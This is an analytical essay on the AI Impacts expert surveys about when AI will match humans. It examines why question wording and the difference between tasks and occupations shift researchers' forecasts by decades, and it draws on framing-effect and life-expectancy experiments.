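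Respondents in 2022 and 2023 gave later dates than those in 2016 for truck drivers, surgeons and retail salespeople, but an earlier date for AI researchers. All four dates moved earlier between 2022 and 2023. In the journal version, Grace and colleagues rank the milestones by how far their dates moved in that year. AI researcher falls between HLMI, which moved 13 years earlier, and FAOL, which moved 48, so its date must have moved by an amount between those two. They plot the 2023 date on a chart but don't state it in the main text, so an exact comparison with the HLMI date is possible only for 2016.

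The 2023 respondents also tended to think that work like their own would be automated late. When naming an occupation likely to be among the last automated, they most often chose one in computing and mathematics (91 answers), followed by the sciences (77) and healthcare (56). They had just been asked about AI researchers, which may have brought their own field to mind.

Forecasts for single tasks are much closer to the HLMI date. In 2023, respondents expected HLMI in 24 years. They expected AI to be able to carry out a machine learning study and write it up as a good conference paper, a large part of an AI researcher's job, in 19 years. They expected the last of the 39 tasks, solving a long-standing problem in mathematics such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, to become feasible in 27 years. Strictly, HLMI can't arrive before the last task is done, so this order is wrong too, but only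 by three years. The comparison is loose because the question about single tasks counted a task as feasible if a top laboratory could build a system for it within a year.

The 2023 survey had a third way of estimating when AI would reach human-level performance, and it gave a date near the one for HLMI. It asked researchers how much of the distance to human level their own area of AI had covered since they started working in it. If progress continued at the same pace, the median projection reached human level in 19 years. This measure covers one area at a time and not all human work, so it isn't a direct check on either milestone. Still, of the two, FAOL is the outlier among the survey's forecasts.

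### How it compares with the question-form gap

Asking about occupations instead of tasks changes the forecasts much more than asking for probabilities instead of years. In 2023, asking for probabilities doubled the forecast time to HLMI, from 17 years to 34. Asking about occupations nearly quadrupled the pooled forecast, from 24 years to 93. In 2016 the ratios were smaller, at about 1.4 for asking for probabilities instead of years and 2.7 for asking about occupations instead of tasks.

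The gap between tasks and occupations is also larger than the best-known disagreement between groups of respondents. In 2016, people who had studied in North America expected HLMI 44 years later than people who had studied in Asia. The gap between tasks and occupations was 95 years among those who had studied in North America and 74 years among those who had studied in Asia.

The question-form gap is easier to interpret than the gap between HLMI and FAOL, because both forms ask about the same milestone and differ only in answer format. HLMI and FAOL have different definitions, and the questions leading up to them also differ. Random assignment therefore shows that changing the question moved the date, but not which part of the change was responsible.

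The two effects can add up. In the 2023 data, the earliest 50% date for HLMI is 2040, from people asked for a year. The pooled 50% date for FAOL is 2116, and the date from people asked for probabilities would be even later if that wording makes FAOL dates later too. A single survey of one population in one month can therefore produce 50% dates at least 76 years apart.

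## The view that researchers build a date only when asked

Both gaps are easy to explain if most respondents had no date in mind before they opened the survey. On this view, a researcher who reads the question about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) works out an answer on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind, and a differently worded question brings other things to mind.

### Who argues for it

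Scott Alexander has made the fullest case for this view. In June 2017, on his blog Slate Star Codex, he compared the 2016 dates for all tasks and all occupations and wrote that the difference "makes it hard to argue AI experts actually have a strong opinion on this". In *Through a Glass Darkly*, a 2023 essay for the magazine *Asterisk*, he explained how the difference could arise by comparing it to a 2010 poll in which more people supported the right of "gays" to serve in the military than the right of "homosexuals". He doubts that anybody was confused about whether the two words mean the same thing. He thinks people with a firm opinion would have given the same answer to both questions, but people without a clear opinion made one up when the pollster asked, and the word in the question tipped some of them one way or the other.

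Alexander thinks most AI researchers are like the people without a clear opinion. Many had written a computer vision program or helped robot arms assemble cars, and may never have thought about human-level AI in the survey's terms.

The survey offers some support for this view. In 2023, respondents reported how much thought they had given to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods (2025), only 10.3% chose the top answer, that the subject had been a particular interest of theirs. But some of the other 90% must have chosen the next answer down, which was for people who had "thought enough to have my own views". The question was also about social impacts, which a person can think about for years without settling on a date.

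Researchers also seem to know little about each other's dates. Grace and colleagues asked 671 of the 2023 respondents how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when HLMI would exist, and 44% said "not much", although individual forecasts differed by many decades. People who often discussed these dates with colleagues would presumably have noticed how widely they varied.

Few dispute that wording sways expert forecasts. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* lists framing effects among the limitations of expert surveys, and AI Impacts agrees that the predictions are often inconsistent across versions of a question. Commentators disagree about what one can still learn from the surveys. Peter (2017), in *Do AI Experts Exist?*, a post on the Bayesian Investor Blog, called the 2016 results "bizarre". Alexander concluded in 2017 that the survey still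 shows that AI researchers are very unsure.

In the 2024 blog post *AI Impacts Survey*, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that the contrast between 2047 for all tasks and 2116 for all occupations "makes no sense", and suspected that respondents were avoiding hard thought about what would follow HLMI. He still takes 2047 as the researchers' real opinion, because he believes they were thinking more clearly about that question, and treats 2116 as meaningless except in comparison with other answers to the same wording. He gives little reason for trusting 2047 beyond finding it reasonable. It is also an odd date to treat as a settled opinion, since it pools answers from two groups whose dates were 17 years apart.

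Alexander's other argument concerns how dates move between surveys. Platt's Law, named after the writer Charles Platt, is that forecasts always put transformative AI about 30 years away. That is far enough off that nobody will ask which current research leads there, and near enough that the forecaster doesn't seem to be claiming that some obstacle is permanent. If respondents pick a distance that sounds right, their date should slip by one year for every year that passes, whereas a settled date shouldn't slip at all unless they learn something new. Alexander compared the 2016 and 2022 dates for 32 narrow milestones and found a median slip of three years over the six years between surveys.

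A date that slips from one survey to the next is weaker evidence for this view than it looks, because a person with coherent beliefs can also give a date that slips. Suppose a researcher thinks a milestone has the same chance of arriving in each year until it arrives. In 2016 she gives it a 50% chance of arriving within six years. If it still hasn't arrived in 2022, she will again give it a 50% chance within six years. Her date has slipped from 2022 to 2028, although she didn't make up either answer.

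Errors about milestones that machines had already reached are harder to excuse. Alexander's judges agreed that in 2019 a program became good enough to win the World Series of Poker, but the 2022 respondents gave 2027 as the date. He considers whether they distrusted a question about something that had already happened, but doubts it because their dates were also years too late for five milestones that ChatGPT reached about three months after the survey closed. A forecast that misses a public event from three years earlier probably didn't come from careful thought, though the error doesn't show that the person had no belief about poker.

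### What the random groups can prove

The random assignment of question forms supports a stronger argument than any of these. The two groups held the same mix of beliefs before they read the questions. If every respondent also had a settled forecast and would report it faithfully in either form, the groups' raw medians would differ only by chance.

A 2017 AI Impacts blog post gives the whole 2016 sample's raw medians for both HLMI and full automation of labor (FAOL).

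| Milestone | Fixed years: median probability | Fixed probabilities: median years until 10%, 50% and 90% |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 1%, 10% and 30% within 10, 20 and 40 years | 15, 40 and 100 |
| FAOL | 0%, 0.01% and 3% within 10, 20 and 50 years | 50, 90 and 200 |

The median person in the fixed-probabilities group gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 40 years, and the median person in the fixed-years group gave it 30%. This is the comparison for which the 49-person panel of 2016 and 2019 was too small. Here each group had about 130 people, if the split was even. The FAOL answers overlap only at 50 years, where the fixed-probabilities median was 10% and the fixed-years median was 3%. (The paper on the 2016 wave gives 100 years instead of 90 for the middle FAOL answer, which makes no difference at that point.)

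Neither comparison relies on a fitted curve, and the gap in the much larger 2023 wave is too big to be due to chance. So the supposition must be false for at least some respondents, who would have given an incompatible answer if they had been in the other group.

The surveys can't show how many researchers would contradict themselves across the two forms, because nobody answered both. As an invented example, suppose that 55 of every 100 researchers would name 40 years or sooner for a 50% chance of HLMI, but only 40 of every 100 would give it at least a 50% chance within 40 years. At least 15 in every 100 would then contradict themselves. The number could be as high as 95, if all 55 who name 40 years or sooner gave less than 50% on the other form and 40 of the remaining 45 gave 50% or more. The totals would still differ by only 15, because people who contradict themselves in opposite directions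 cancel out.

It is just as hard to tell how inconsistent each person is. The medians can differ by the same amount whether everyone's dates move by a few years or most people are consistent and a minority's dates move by a century.

In Alexander's poll example, wording changes the answers of people on the margin but not of those with firm opinions. A modest difference between groups fits that example well. His conclusion that the experts have no strong opinion requires wording to change the answers of a large share of them, which is possible, but the comparison of groups doesn't establish it. The 2023 data could help, because the team knows how much thought each respondent had given to smarter-than-human machines. If people without settled dates cause the gap, it should be much smaller among the 10% with a particular interest in the subject and larger among those who can't remember thinking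 about it.

The same reasoning is less secure when applied to tasks and occupations, because it must also assume that the two definitions pick out the same event, which is disputed. Still, researchers may plausibly be constructing their dates here too. Grace and colleagues think that dating four particular occupations before FAOL may have shifted people's expectations overall. In his 2017 post, Alexander suggested why examples might push dates later. A researcher may imagine that writing a bestseller takes little more than being good with words, but know in detail what it would take to automate her own job. A list of real jobs invites more detailed thinking than the phrase "every task" does.

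### Experiments outside AI

The two question forms matter to decision analysts because they regularly need to elicit probability curves from experts. *A Comparison of Two Probability Encoding Methods* (Abbas, Budescu and colleagues, 2008) compares the forms using a probability wheel, a disc with a colored sector. Participants compare a bet that the spinner will land in the sector with a bet that an uncertain quantity will fall below a given value. In the fixed-probability method, the sector stays the same and the value changes until the two bets seem equally good. In the fixed-value method, the value stays the same and the comparison yields the probability that the quantity will fall below it.

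Asking about fixed values worked slightly but consistently better. The probabilities were more likely to rise as they should, and the estimates were more accurate and more precise. The method was also a little faster, and most participants preferred it, which suggests that they had tried both. ESPAI's fixed-years question is a fixed-value question in which the values are years.

A larger and more recent study asked the same people both ways, and it suggests the opposite about forecast quality. Zhu, Petrov and colleagues (2024), in a conference poster titled *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*, recruited 1,147 people online for seven surveys, five of them about forecasting. Participants forecast quantities such as the dollar-ruble exchange rate on a given day. In one format, they divided 100% among five ranges of values. In the other, they named the values that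 the outcome had a 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 95% chance of not exceeding. Each person answered the same two sets of questions in the first and last of the five forecasting surveys, with the formats swapped.

The team measured whether people who forecast well on one occasion also did so on another. The correlation between people's accuracy in the first and last of these surveys was .58 with fixed probabilities and .26 with fixed values. Cronbach's alpha, which measures how well a person's scores on different questions agree (1 is the maximum), ranged from .54 to .76 for fixed probabilities and from .06 to .56 for fixed values. Part of this difference may come from the scoring, since each format had its own accuracy formula. In the team's simulations, the formula for fixed values was poor at distinguishing good forecasters from bad ones when events turned out as expected.

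David Budescu worked on both studies. Their results don't really conflict, because Abbas and colleagues looked at the quality of the estimates, while Zhu and colleagues looked at how reliably a format identifies good forecasters. Zhu and colleagues also found some fixed-probabilities answers in which the five values fell, or rose and then fell, when they should have kept rising, so neither format prevents incoherent answers.

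Neither study reports a shift like the one in ESPAI, which is an important omission for the constructed-answer view. Zhu and colleagues' design could have detected one, because a person's two answers about the same exchange rate can be compared directly. But the poster compares accuracy across formats, and a person can be equally accurate in both while giving systematically higher values in one.

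Research on life expectancy gives more direct evidence that people construct answers about future dates. In *Life Expectancy as a Constructed Belief* (2013), Payne, Sagara and colleagues asked some people for the chance that they would live to various ages and others for the chance that they would die by those ages. Half of the respondents got each version, according to the Russell Sage Foundation, which funded the work. The chances of living to an age and of dying by it must add up to 100%, so random halves should imply the same life expectancy. Across three studies and 2,300 respondents, the "live to" version implied life expectancies 7.38 to 9.17 years longer. For somebody with about 30 years left, that is roughly a quarter of the remaining time, similar in proportion to the question-form gap in the 2016 AI survey.

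Payne and colleagues conclude that beliefs about longevity are "constructed at the time of judgment". Most people know far more about their own health and family history than any researcher knows about when HLMI will arrive. If wording moves their answers about longevity by eight years, it probably affects AI forecasts too.

A question's wording can also affect later answers. Kerry and Embretson randomly gave 207 full-time workers aged 45 to 60 one of the two versions, and those asked about dying by a certain age then saw their future as more limited. This resembles the suggestion that estimating when four occupations will be automated changes how respondents see the automation of all occupations.

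The life-expectancy experiments don't imply that asking about fixed years will produce later dates for AI. Payne and colleagues fixed an age and asked for a probability in both versions of their question, and changed only how they described the event. The equivalent for AI would be to ask one group for the chance that HLMI will have arrived by 2050 and another for the chance that it won't have.

Comerford and Robinson (2017), in *Die-by framing both lengthens and shortens life*, varied the answer format as well as the question wording. When people gave probabilities, the "die by" wording shortened their estimated life expectancy by six years, much as before. When they named a single age, it lengthened the estimate by three years, and a second study with 2,000 Britons found the same reversal. The answer format can therefore change the direction of a wording effect as well as its size. This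 fits very well with the idea that people construct their answers when asked, and it is also a reason not to predict the direction of a wording effect from general principles.

Before the 2016 survey, AI Impacts tried its questions on workers from Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. They too gave later dates in the fixed-years form, on most of the questions. This is the only result from outside the surveys of AI researchers that matches the direction found in them. That direction therefore probably depends little on what AI researchers know about AI.

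### How a list of years could push the date back

The first answer on the fixed-years form may lower the other two. The 10-year question comes first. Ten years is close enough to picture, so the respondent may imagine today's machines, with all their failings, and write a number near zero. She may then adjust upwards from that number for the later dates, but not by enough.

The 2016 medians of 1%, 10% and 30% look like the result of such a process. A gamma curve with shape 2 and scale 36 passes close to them, at 3%, 11% and 31%, and reaches 50% after about 60 years, compared with the other group's answer of 40 years. This curve is based on only three medians and is not the survey's aggregate forecast, but the ratio of 40 to 60 (0.67) is close to the regression estimate of 0.71 for the same wave.

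The 2019 answers about single tasks are hard to reconcile with the simplest form of this explanation. If respondents always gave near years tiny probabilities, a list of 1, 5 and 10 years should have pushed the fixed-years dates even later, but it made most of the clearly comparable ones earlier than the fixed-probabilities dates. Perhaps respondents take the list as a hint about what range is realistic and spread their probabilities over it. The answers about the history essay fit this, since the median chance was 50% at the middle year on the list in both 2016 and 2019, although the 2019 list covered a much shorter span. Faster progress is unlikely to explain this, because the fixed-probabilities date for the essay moved further away between the two surveys.

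Respondents don't fill in the list of years mechanically, since the probability they gave for AI writing a bestseller was nowhere near 50% at the middle year in either survey. But if they take the list as a hint, one that runs to 40 years suggests that HLMI could easily take that long, and they give late dates.

The other possible mechanism affects the fixed-probabilities group. Someone who has to name a year may avoid a very distant one because "150 years" sounds either absurdly precise or like a claim that the problem is hopeless. She instead says something like 40 years, even though she would have given a probability below 50% if the survey had asked about 40 years directly. This is Platt's Law applied to a single answer. If so, the fixed-years dates are later only by comparison, because the fixed-probabilities dates are too early.

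Respondents were fairly willing to name distant years, however. In 2016 the median answer for a 90% chance was 100 years for HLMI and 200 for FAOL. Reluctance to name distant years also can't explain the gap for near milestones. In 2016 the two groups disagreed widely about the history essay, but even the later date was only 20 years away, which is too soon for such reluctance to matter. The reluctance may add something to the gap for HLMI, but the gap for the essay must have another cause. The better explanation is that respondents treat the list of years as a hint, because it accounts for both gaps, although no ESPAI wave has tested it by giving random groups different lists for the same milestone.

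### Vague beliefs

Even if all of this is true, the researchers may have had real but imprecise beliefs. Suppose a researcher is confident that HLMI is decades away and fairly likely this century. Her most precise view is that the chance within 40 years is between 30% and 50%, and that the chance will reach 50% in 40 to 60 years. She answers 30% when asked for the chance within 40 years, and 40 years when asked when the chance will reach 50%. No single probability curve fits both answers, but each fairly reports what she thinks. Her belief is still informative, because it rules out a 50% chance within ten years.

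Philosophy and psychology give this reply some support. *Probing the Quantitative-Qualitative Divide in Probabilistic Reasoning* (2023) notes that people's everyday judgments about which of two events is more probable routinely violate even the most basic axioms of probability. Checking whether someone's comparisons are consistent becomes unmanageable beyond a few events because the number of pairs grows so quickly. Current elicitation methods therefore tend to collect some of a person's judgments without requiring a complete and coherent set. If beliefs had to be fully coherent, almost nobody would have any about uncertain matters, so an incoherent pair of answers can't by itself show that a respondent had no belief.

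Adamczewski would similarly prefer a simple summary of the survey to say that experts think full automation is most likely to become feasible between 2048 and 2103, instead of naming the median year. A 55-year range sounds much less impressive than a single date, but readers are less likely to mistake it for a precise opinion.

The imprecise-belief reply explains why an honest person can give different answers to the two forms of the question, but not why the fixed-years group so regularly gives the later ones. If each respondent chose a point at random within her range, the differences would cancel out. Something in the question must push people towards one end, so the reply still needs one of the mechanisms above. In that case, the respondent believed only the range beforehand and constructed the number when asked.

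To tell a vague belief from no belief, a survey would have to ask the same people both forms of the question, some weeks apart so that they couldn't copy their first answer. A researcher who has a range in mind should give two answers that are fairly close compared with the disagreement between researchers, while one who starts from nothing each time should give answers that differ almost as much as those of two different researchers. Zhu and colleagues used this kind of design for exchange rates, but every ESPAI wave has given each respondent only one form.

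To cover the gap between the question forms in 2023, the range would have to include both 17 and 34 years as the wait for a 50% chance of HLMI, which seems believable for an event without precedent. To cover the gap between tasks and occupations, it would have to include both 24 and 93 years. A researcher that unsure has hardly any view about when machines will match people at all work, unless the two questions made her think of different events.

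## The view that all tasks and all occupations are different events

A researcher who thinks a job is more than the tasks in it can consistently place high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL) decades apart. She might expect machines to outperform people at any task they are given by 2047, and still doubt that a machine could run a hospital ward. If many respondents think like her, the HLMI and FAOL questions concern different events and should get different dates.

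### From every task to every occupation

The argument against her is short. If an occupation is one big task, or a bundle of tasks, then FAOL has arrived by the time HLMI does. For any year t,

P(FAOL by t) ≥ P(HLMI by t),

and a coherent person's 50% date for FAOL can't be later than her 50% date for HLMI.

FAOL doesn't imply HLMI, because HLMI also includes any tasks that aren't part of a current job. So if the dates differ, FAOL should come first. Katja Grace, who leads the survey project, draws this conclusion in Future of Life Institute's *Katja Grace on the Largest Survey of AI Researchers*, a podcast interview about the 2023 wave. On her reading, the gap is very large and in the wrong direction.

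The survey's wording mostly supports her. The FAOL definition calls an occupation "the task" that machines could be built to carry out. FAOL is also slightly easier to reach, because it requires only that such machines "could be built", while HLMI requires that machines "can accomplish" the work. But respondents asked about HLMI never saw the FAOL definition, so they had to decide how much the word "task" covers.

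The bundle version of the argument has a small flaw, because hiring one person for a whole job can cost less than hiring a different person for each task. Suppose a bookkeeper's job consists of ten tasks. Hiring a separate person for each would cost $10 a task, or $100, but one bookkeeper does all ten for $80 because she only has to learn the client's affairs once. Machines that cost $9 a task would be cheaper than people at every task but not at the whole job, which they would do for $90. HLMI would then have arrived before FAOL. However, the machines' costs would only need to fall by another 11% to match the bookkeeper's, so this might explain a gap of a few years but not 69.

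### What a job might add to its tasks

A respondent has to read "task" much more narrowly to separate the milestones by decades. AI researchers have a professional reason to do so, because a task in machine learning is usually a well-defined problem with specified inputs and a way to score the output, such as translating a set of sentences or recognizing the objects in a photograph. Someone who uses the word this way at work could read "every task" as "every problem that can be specified and scored".

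Most jobs also involve work that nobody has specified. A surgeon decides whether to operate, and a good research engineer notices that the experiment she was told to run can't answer the question. If these things don't count as tasks, machines could do every task and still be unable to do the job. Grace says in the interview that some of her colleagues think occupations contain things that tasks leave out. She accepts that combining the tasks may require something extra, but would not expect that to take another 50 years once machines could do every task.

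Writers on automation often warn against treating jobs as the sum of their tasks. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) says that predicting job automation from benchmarks is fundamentally flawed, even with GDPval, an OpenAI test built from realistic job tasks with the help of hundreds of experts. *The Last Ten Per Cent*, an essay from EIG, an American economic policy institute, points out that two occupations can have the same average exposure to AI even if the exposed work in one is concentrated in a few tasks. Better automation can even make the remaining human work more valuable, as long as the job still needs a person at some bottleneck.

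These are good reasons to expect jobs to outlast the automation of most of their tasks, but weaker reasons to expect them to outlast the automation of every task. If a machine can do nine of a job's ten tasks, the job still needs a person for the tenth. HLMI includes the tenth, unless it is something nobody would call a task.

The dates for AI researchers fit the narrow reading quite well. Respondents expected AI to write a good machine learning paper much sooner than to do an AI researcher's whole job, though the two dates come from different survey waves. Writing one paper is easier to assign as a task than deciding, for the next thirty years, which papers are worth writing.

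A job might also add responsibility and trust. Patients may want a human to answer for an operation, and a court may want a human judge. *A taxonomy of jobs deeply resistant to TAI automation*, an informal article on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that some jobs will resist automation even after transformative AI (TAI) outperforms people in all cognitive and physical labor. That may well be true of the labor market, but it doesn't separate HLMI from FAOL as the survey defines them, because both definitions exclude any advantage that comes simply from being human, such as a surgeon being preferred only for being human.

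Respondents may have forgotten this exclusion, particularly if the word "occupation" made them think of priests and judges, but there is some evidence that most didn't. Grace and colleagues sorted the occupations that respondents had named as likely to be automated last, and neither law nor social and religious work was among the top five categories. Computing and science were the two most common, management came fourth with 49 answers, and the arts, entertainment, sports and media came fifth with 39. Management and healthcare do rely on trust, but computing and science are hard to automate mainly because the work is difficult.

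The same list counts against the idea that respondents thought of tasks as only mental but of occupations as physical too. If they had dated FAOL late because of robotics, one would expect more of them to name plumbers or builders. They also didn't expect automating physical work to take anything like a century. One of the survey's single tasks was wiring a new house, which respondents in 2023 expected AI to manage in 17 years, sooner than HLMI. Slow progress in robotics also can't explain the late date for automating AI researchers, who work mostly at a computer.

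### How long a wait respondents expect after HLMI

Another question in the survey gives a rough limit on how much of the gap the narrow reading can explain. It asked respondents to assume that HLMI will exist at some point, and to estimate the chance that machine intelligence "vastly better than humans at all professions" would exist within two years and within thirty years of that point. According to AI Impacts, the medians of the 282 answers in 2023 were 10% and 60%.

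Machines vastly better than people at all professions would exceed what FAOL requires. So by these answers, FAOL should be at least 60% likely within thirty years of HLMI, even if some respondents think a job involves more than its tasks.

Adding this wait to the forecast for HLMI gives an approximate date. The constant-chance formula from the section on the two gaps turns "60% within thirty years" into a chance of about 3% a year. HLMI, with a 50% chance within 24 years, also has a chance of about 3% a year. If the second wait starts when the first one ends, and its length doesn't depend on when HLMI arrives, the probability that both are over within t years is

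1 − (1 + 0.03t)e^(−0.03t),

which reaches 50% after about 56 years, in 2079. The FAOL group gave 2116 for a milestone that should be easier to reach.

On these figures, a real difference between tasks and jobs could explain at most about 32 of the 69 years, leaving 37 unexplained. The estimate is rough because it uses medians where the survey's published curves use averages, and the sample of 282 people is small. Respondents may also have taken "thirty years" as a hint that thirty years was a long time to wait. The question defines "vastly better" as vastly more capable *or* vastly cheaper, so a very cheap machine that is slightly worse than a person might count. Still, only a large error could account for the remaining gap between 2079 and 2116.

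This question refers to "all professions", and people still didn't give dates in the next century. Asking about jobs is therefore probably not enough by itself to produce the late FAOL dates, and something else about the FAOL questions seems to matter.

### What the survey's authors suspect

Grace and colleagues have never claimed to know what causes the gap between the HLMI and FAOL dates. Their fullest list of possible causes is in the preprint on the 2023 survey. They write that the gap "would seem to be a framing effect" insofar as the two milestones are the same event, but add that the relationship between tasks and occupations is debatable. They then name two differences between the sets of questions. Only the HLMI respondents were told to assume that science continues without major disruption, and only the FAOL respondents first had to think about particular occupations.

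The preprint also suggests two possible misreadings, based on the team's experience of testing questions. People might count physical work when thinking about occupations but not tasks, or they might take FAOL to require that employers adopt the machines. The 2025 journal version's discussion of the gap omits both misreadings but keeps the two differences between the blocks. It adds that respondents may see the two milestones as less closely connected than the authors do.

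The evidence for the misreadings was thin. The team tests new questions in interviews with computer science graduate students and others. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Grace recalls that some people misread the questions even when the text was explicit, but she describes this as perhaps one instance in a small group. Portfolio reports that the team behind the newest results, from 2024, still finds it unclear why the gap is so large, and thinks that the definitions and the wording of the questions may both contribute.

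### From "could be automated" to "will be automated"

The adoption reading is the more plausible of the two misreadings. Epoch AI's *Challenges in predicting AI automation* argues that most forecasting methods estimate how soon AI will have the technical capacity to do a task, and neglect costs, incentives, the reorganization of work and the decisions societies make. A respondent who considers these factors when she reads about FAOL will give a much later date. If she also believes that some jobs will always go to people, she could give a date centuries away or answer "never". The adoption reading can therefore produce a gap of any size without any disagreement about what machines will be able to do.

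The instruction to consider feasibility, not adoption, rules out this reading, but it is much easier to forget in the FAOL version. HLMI respondents saw it in the same paragraph as the definition of HLMI. FAOL respondents saw it at the start of the block, in the definition of a "fully automatable" occupation. They then gave three numbers for each of four occupations, and named a fifth and gave a date for it, before reaching the FAOL question. In the 2022 questionnaire (AI Impacts, 2022), the FAOL question comes straight after these occupation questions and doesn't repeat the instruction. The question is how likely it is that full automation of labor "will happen" within the next 10, 20 or 50 years.

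The names add to the confusion, because "high-level machine intelligence" suggests a laboratory result and "full automation of labor" suggests a change in the economy. Even professional readers get this wrong, as in the 2026 review of forecasting methods.

The dates for single occupations count against this explanation. If respondents in 2016 had been thinking of adoption, their answers would have meant a 50% chance that all truck drivers would lose their jobs by 2027. They were much more likely estimating when machines would be able to do the work, as the instruction asked.

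Respondents may have switched from thinking about feasibility to thinking about adoption when they reached the words "will happen", but that could explain at most 42 of the 77 years between HLMI and FAOL in the 2016 wave. Before they reached the FAOL question, respondents in that wave had already put the automation of AI researchers at least 35 years after HLMI. Slow adoption would also be a strange explanation for that late date, since employers of AI researchers are among the last people one would expect to leave a better and cheaper AI researcher unused for decades.

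Mowshowitz finds it hard to believe that respondents had adoption in mind. He asks whether they really expect AI that does everything better than people to go unused for several generations, including two in which AI does the AI research. A law could cause such a delay for surgeons or judges, but a delay across all work would require employers everywhere to keep paying more for worse results. It seems unlikely that many respondents pictured that world and found it plausible. They may not have pictured it, since nobody had to give both dates.

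### Four jobs and then a fifth

The list of occupations could push FAOL dates later. FAOL can't arrive before machines can do the hardest job, so a respondent who has just written that automating the job of AI researcher is 100 years away must give FAOL at least 100 years to be consistent. She has also had to think of another job that will be among the last to be automated, and date that one too. Respondents asked about HLMI have no such earlier answers to stay consistent with.

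Because the HLMI definition says "every" task, respondents need to make the same search for the hardest case, but the question doesn't prompt them to do so. In the podcast, Grace guesses that people who read "all tasks" think of tasks like cleaning the floor or writing an essay, not taking over Europe in a war. She thinks people who read "occupations" picture typical occupations, which are already big and complicated. If she is right, both groups were asked about nearly the same event but had different examples of the work in mind.

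Unlike most of the other explanations, this one implies that the HLMI date is too early by the researchers' own standards. Both definitions require looking for the last thing that machines will master, and the FAOL group did something close to that. If the list of jobs explains the difference between the groups, 2116 may be closer to the date researchers would give for tasks after thinking of some hard ones.

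Examples can also mislead, so 2116 may still not be a careful forecast. Respondents may feel that each job should get a noticeably later date than the one before, and so give dates that are too far in the future. There is a small sign that this didn't happen. If the survey presented the jobs in the order Grace and colleagues list them, salespeople came after surgeons, but in 2016 respondents gave salespeople a date 22 years earlier.

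The list also can't explain why respondents expected AI researchers to be automated so late. If that order is right, they had seen at most three other jobs when they gave that answer. Grace hesitates to call this a bias. She points out that AI researchers know their own job best, and that people who expect automated research to speed everything up will put it near the end, because little would be left to automate afterwards. This fits the 2016 FAOL answers, where the dates for AI researchers and for all occupations are fairly close. But it makes the HLMI date harder to understand. If automating AI research is what makes it possible to automate everything else, machines shouldn't be able to do every task several decades before they can do AI research.

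The published data allow a partial test of whether examples matter. The 2023 survey asked each respondent about four of the 39 single tasks, so some people got a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics and others got much easier tasks. If these questions came before the HLMI question, and if examples determine what people imagine, those who got harder tasks should give later HLMI dates. A clear difference would support the idea that examples shift the dates, but it would not show whether four jobs could shift them by 69 years.

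### How much disruption the gap would need

The blocks also differ in that HLMI respondents were told to "assume that human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". FAOL respondents weren't, so they could allow for wars, pandemics or anything else that might stop research. A person who expects such a disaster could coherently give an early date for HLMI and a late one for FAOL, even if she thinks they are the same event.

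For this calculation, suppose that HLMI does imply FAOL. One way for FAOL to have arrived by year t is for science to continue undisturbed until then and for HLMI to arrive in that time. The probability of FAOL is at least the probability of this one route:

P(FAOL by t) ≥ P(no disruption by t) × P(HLMI by t, given no disruption).

The HLMI respondents estimated the last term. Dividing by it gives the highest chance of no disruption that fits the two forecasts, and subtracting that chance from one gives the lowest chance of disruption.

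The published 2023 forecasts give one probability for each year in the table. The constant-chance formula supplies the other, marked as an estimate.

| Year | HLMI without disruption | FAOL | Chance of no disruption, at most | Chance of disruption, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2037 | 33% (estimate) | 10% | 30% | 70% |
| 2047 | 50% | 16% (estimate) | 32% | 68% |
| 2116 | 93% (estimate) | 50% | 54% | 46% |

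The row for 2037 requires the highest chance of disruption, 70%. That chance can't fall to 46% by 2116, because a disruption that has happened by 2037 has also happened by every later year. To explain the gap this way, researchers in 2023 would have had to see at least a 70% chance that something would severely disrupt science within 14 years, or about an 8% chance every year.

The estimates in the table would have to be badly wrong to change this much. The required chance of disruption by 2047 would be as low as 20% only if FAOL had a 40% chance by then. The published forecast gives FAOL a 10% chance by 2037, so its chance would have to quadruple in ten years.

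Even 70% understates how likely a disruption would have to be for this explanation to work, because it assumes that a disruption would rule out FAOL for the whole period. Most disasters would only delay it. If there were still a 10% chance of FAOL by 2047 after a disruption, the required chance of disruption by that year would rise from 68% to 85%. AI research continued when the COVID-19 pandemic closed laboratories and universities around the world, so an event that stopped AI progress for decades would have to be far worse.

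The averages in the table could hide more reasonable individual beliefs. The inequality applies to one person's beliefs, and applying it to the averages of two groups is only safe if people who expect early HLMI are no more worried about disruption than everybody else. The most favorable case for the explanation is that half of the researchers are certain of HLMI by 2047 if science continues, the other half are certain that it won't come by then, and only the first half expect a disruption. The average chance of disruption by 2047 could then be as low as 34%, but the first half would have to put it at 68%, so the explanation still requires half of the researchers to hold an implausible belief.

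The answers about surgeons give another reason for doubt. The same calculation for 2016, when Grace and colleagues found a 10% chance of FAOL within 20 years, puts the chance of no disruption in that time at about 38% at most. The same group of respondents thought it 50% likely that machines could do a surgeon's job within 37 years, with no instruction to ignore disasters. If a disruption would also stop machines from reaching that point, the chance of avoiding one for 37 years must be at least 50%, but it can't be higher than the chance of avoiding one for 20 years. This suggests that respondents weren't assuming a disaster when they dated individual jobs, though it isn't conclusive, because the 2016 group was small and the 38% depends on an interpolated value.

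The explanation also requires respondents to have read the questions very closely. HLMI respondents would have had to change their dates by decades because of one sentence about disruption, and FAOL respondents would have had to notice that their question didn't include the same assumption. Some respondents may well have allowed for a war or a pandemic, which could add a few years to the FAOL date, but a gap of 69 years would require more pessimism than their other answers show.

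## The view that the pooled answers are still informative

Someone who accepts that wording can move these dates by decades may still want to use them. Governments and companies have to plan for some range of dates, and a planner who throws out the surveys needs another guess. Katja Grace argues this way in AI Impacts' FAQ. She describes policies as bets on the future and thinks that, where nobody has a trustworthy model, the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of whoever makes the policy. Her list of the survey's limitations begins with the inconsistency of the predictions, which she would treat as rough estimates.

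Adamczewski's reanalysis of the 2023 wave, which AI Impacts (2024) published in December, is the most thorough attempt to get a usable forecast out of the conflicting answers. He pools the answers about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) with those about full automation of labor (FAOL). In his analysis, the median expert gives the automation of all tasks or occupations a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. AI Impacts' *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* is a short blog post that announces his report and contains no estimates of its own.

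### Four changes to the analysis

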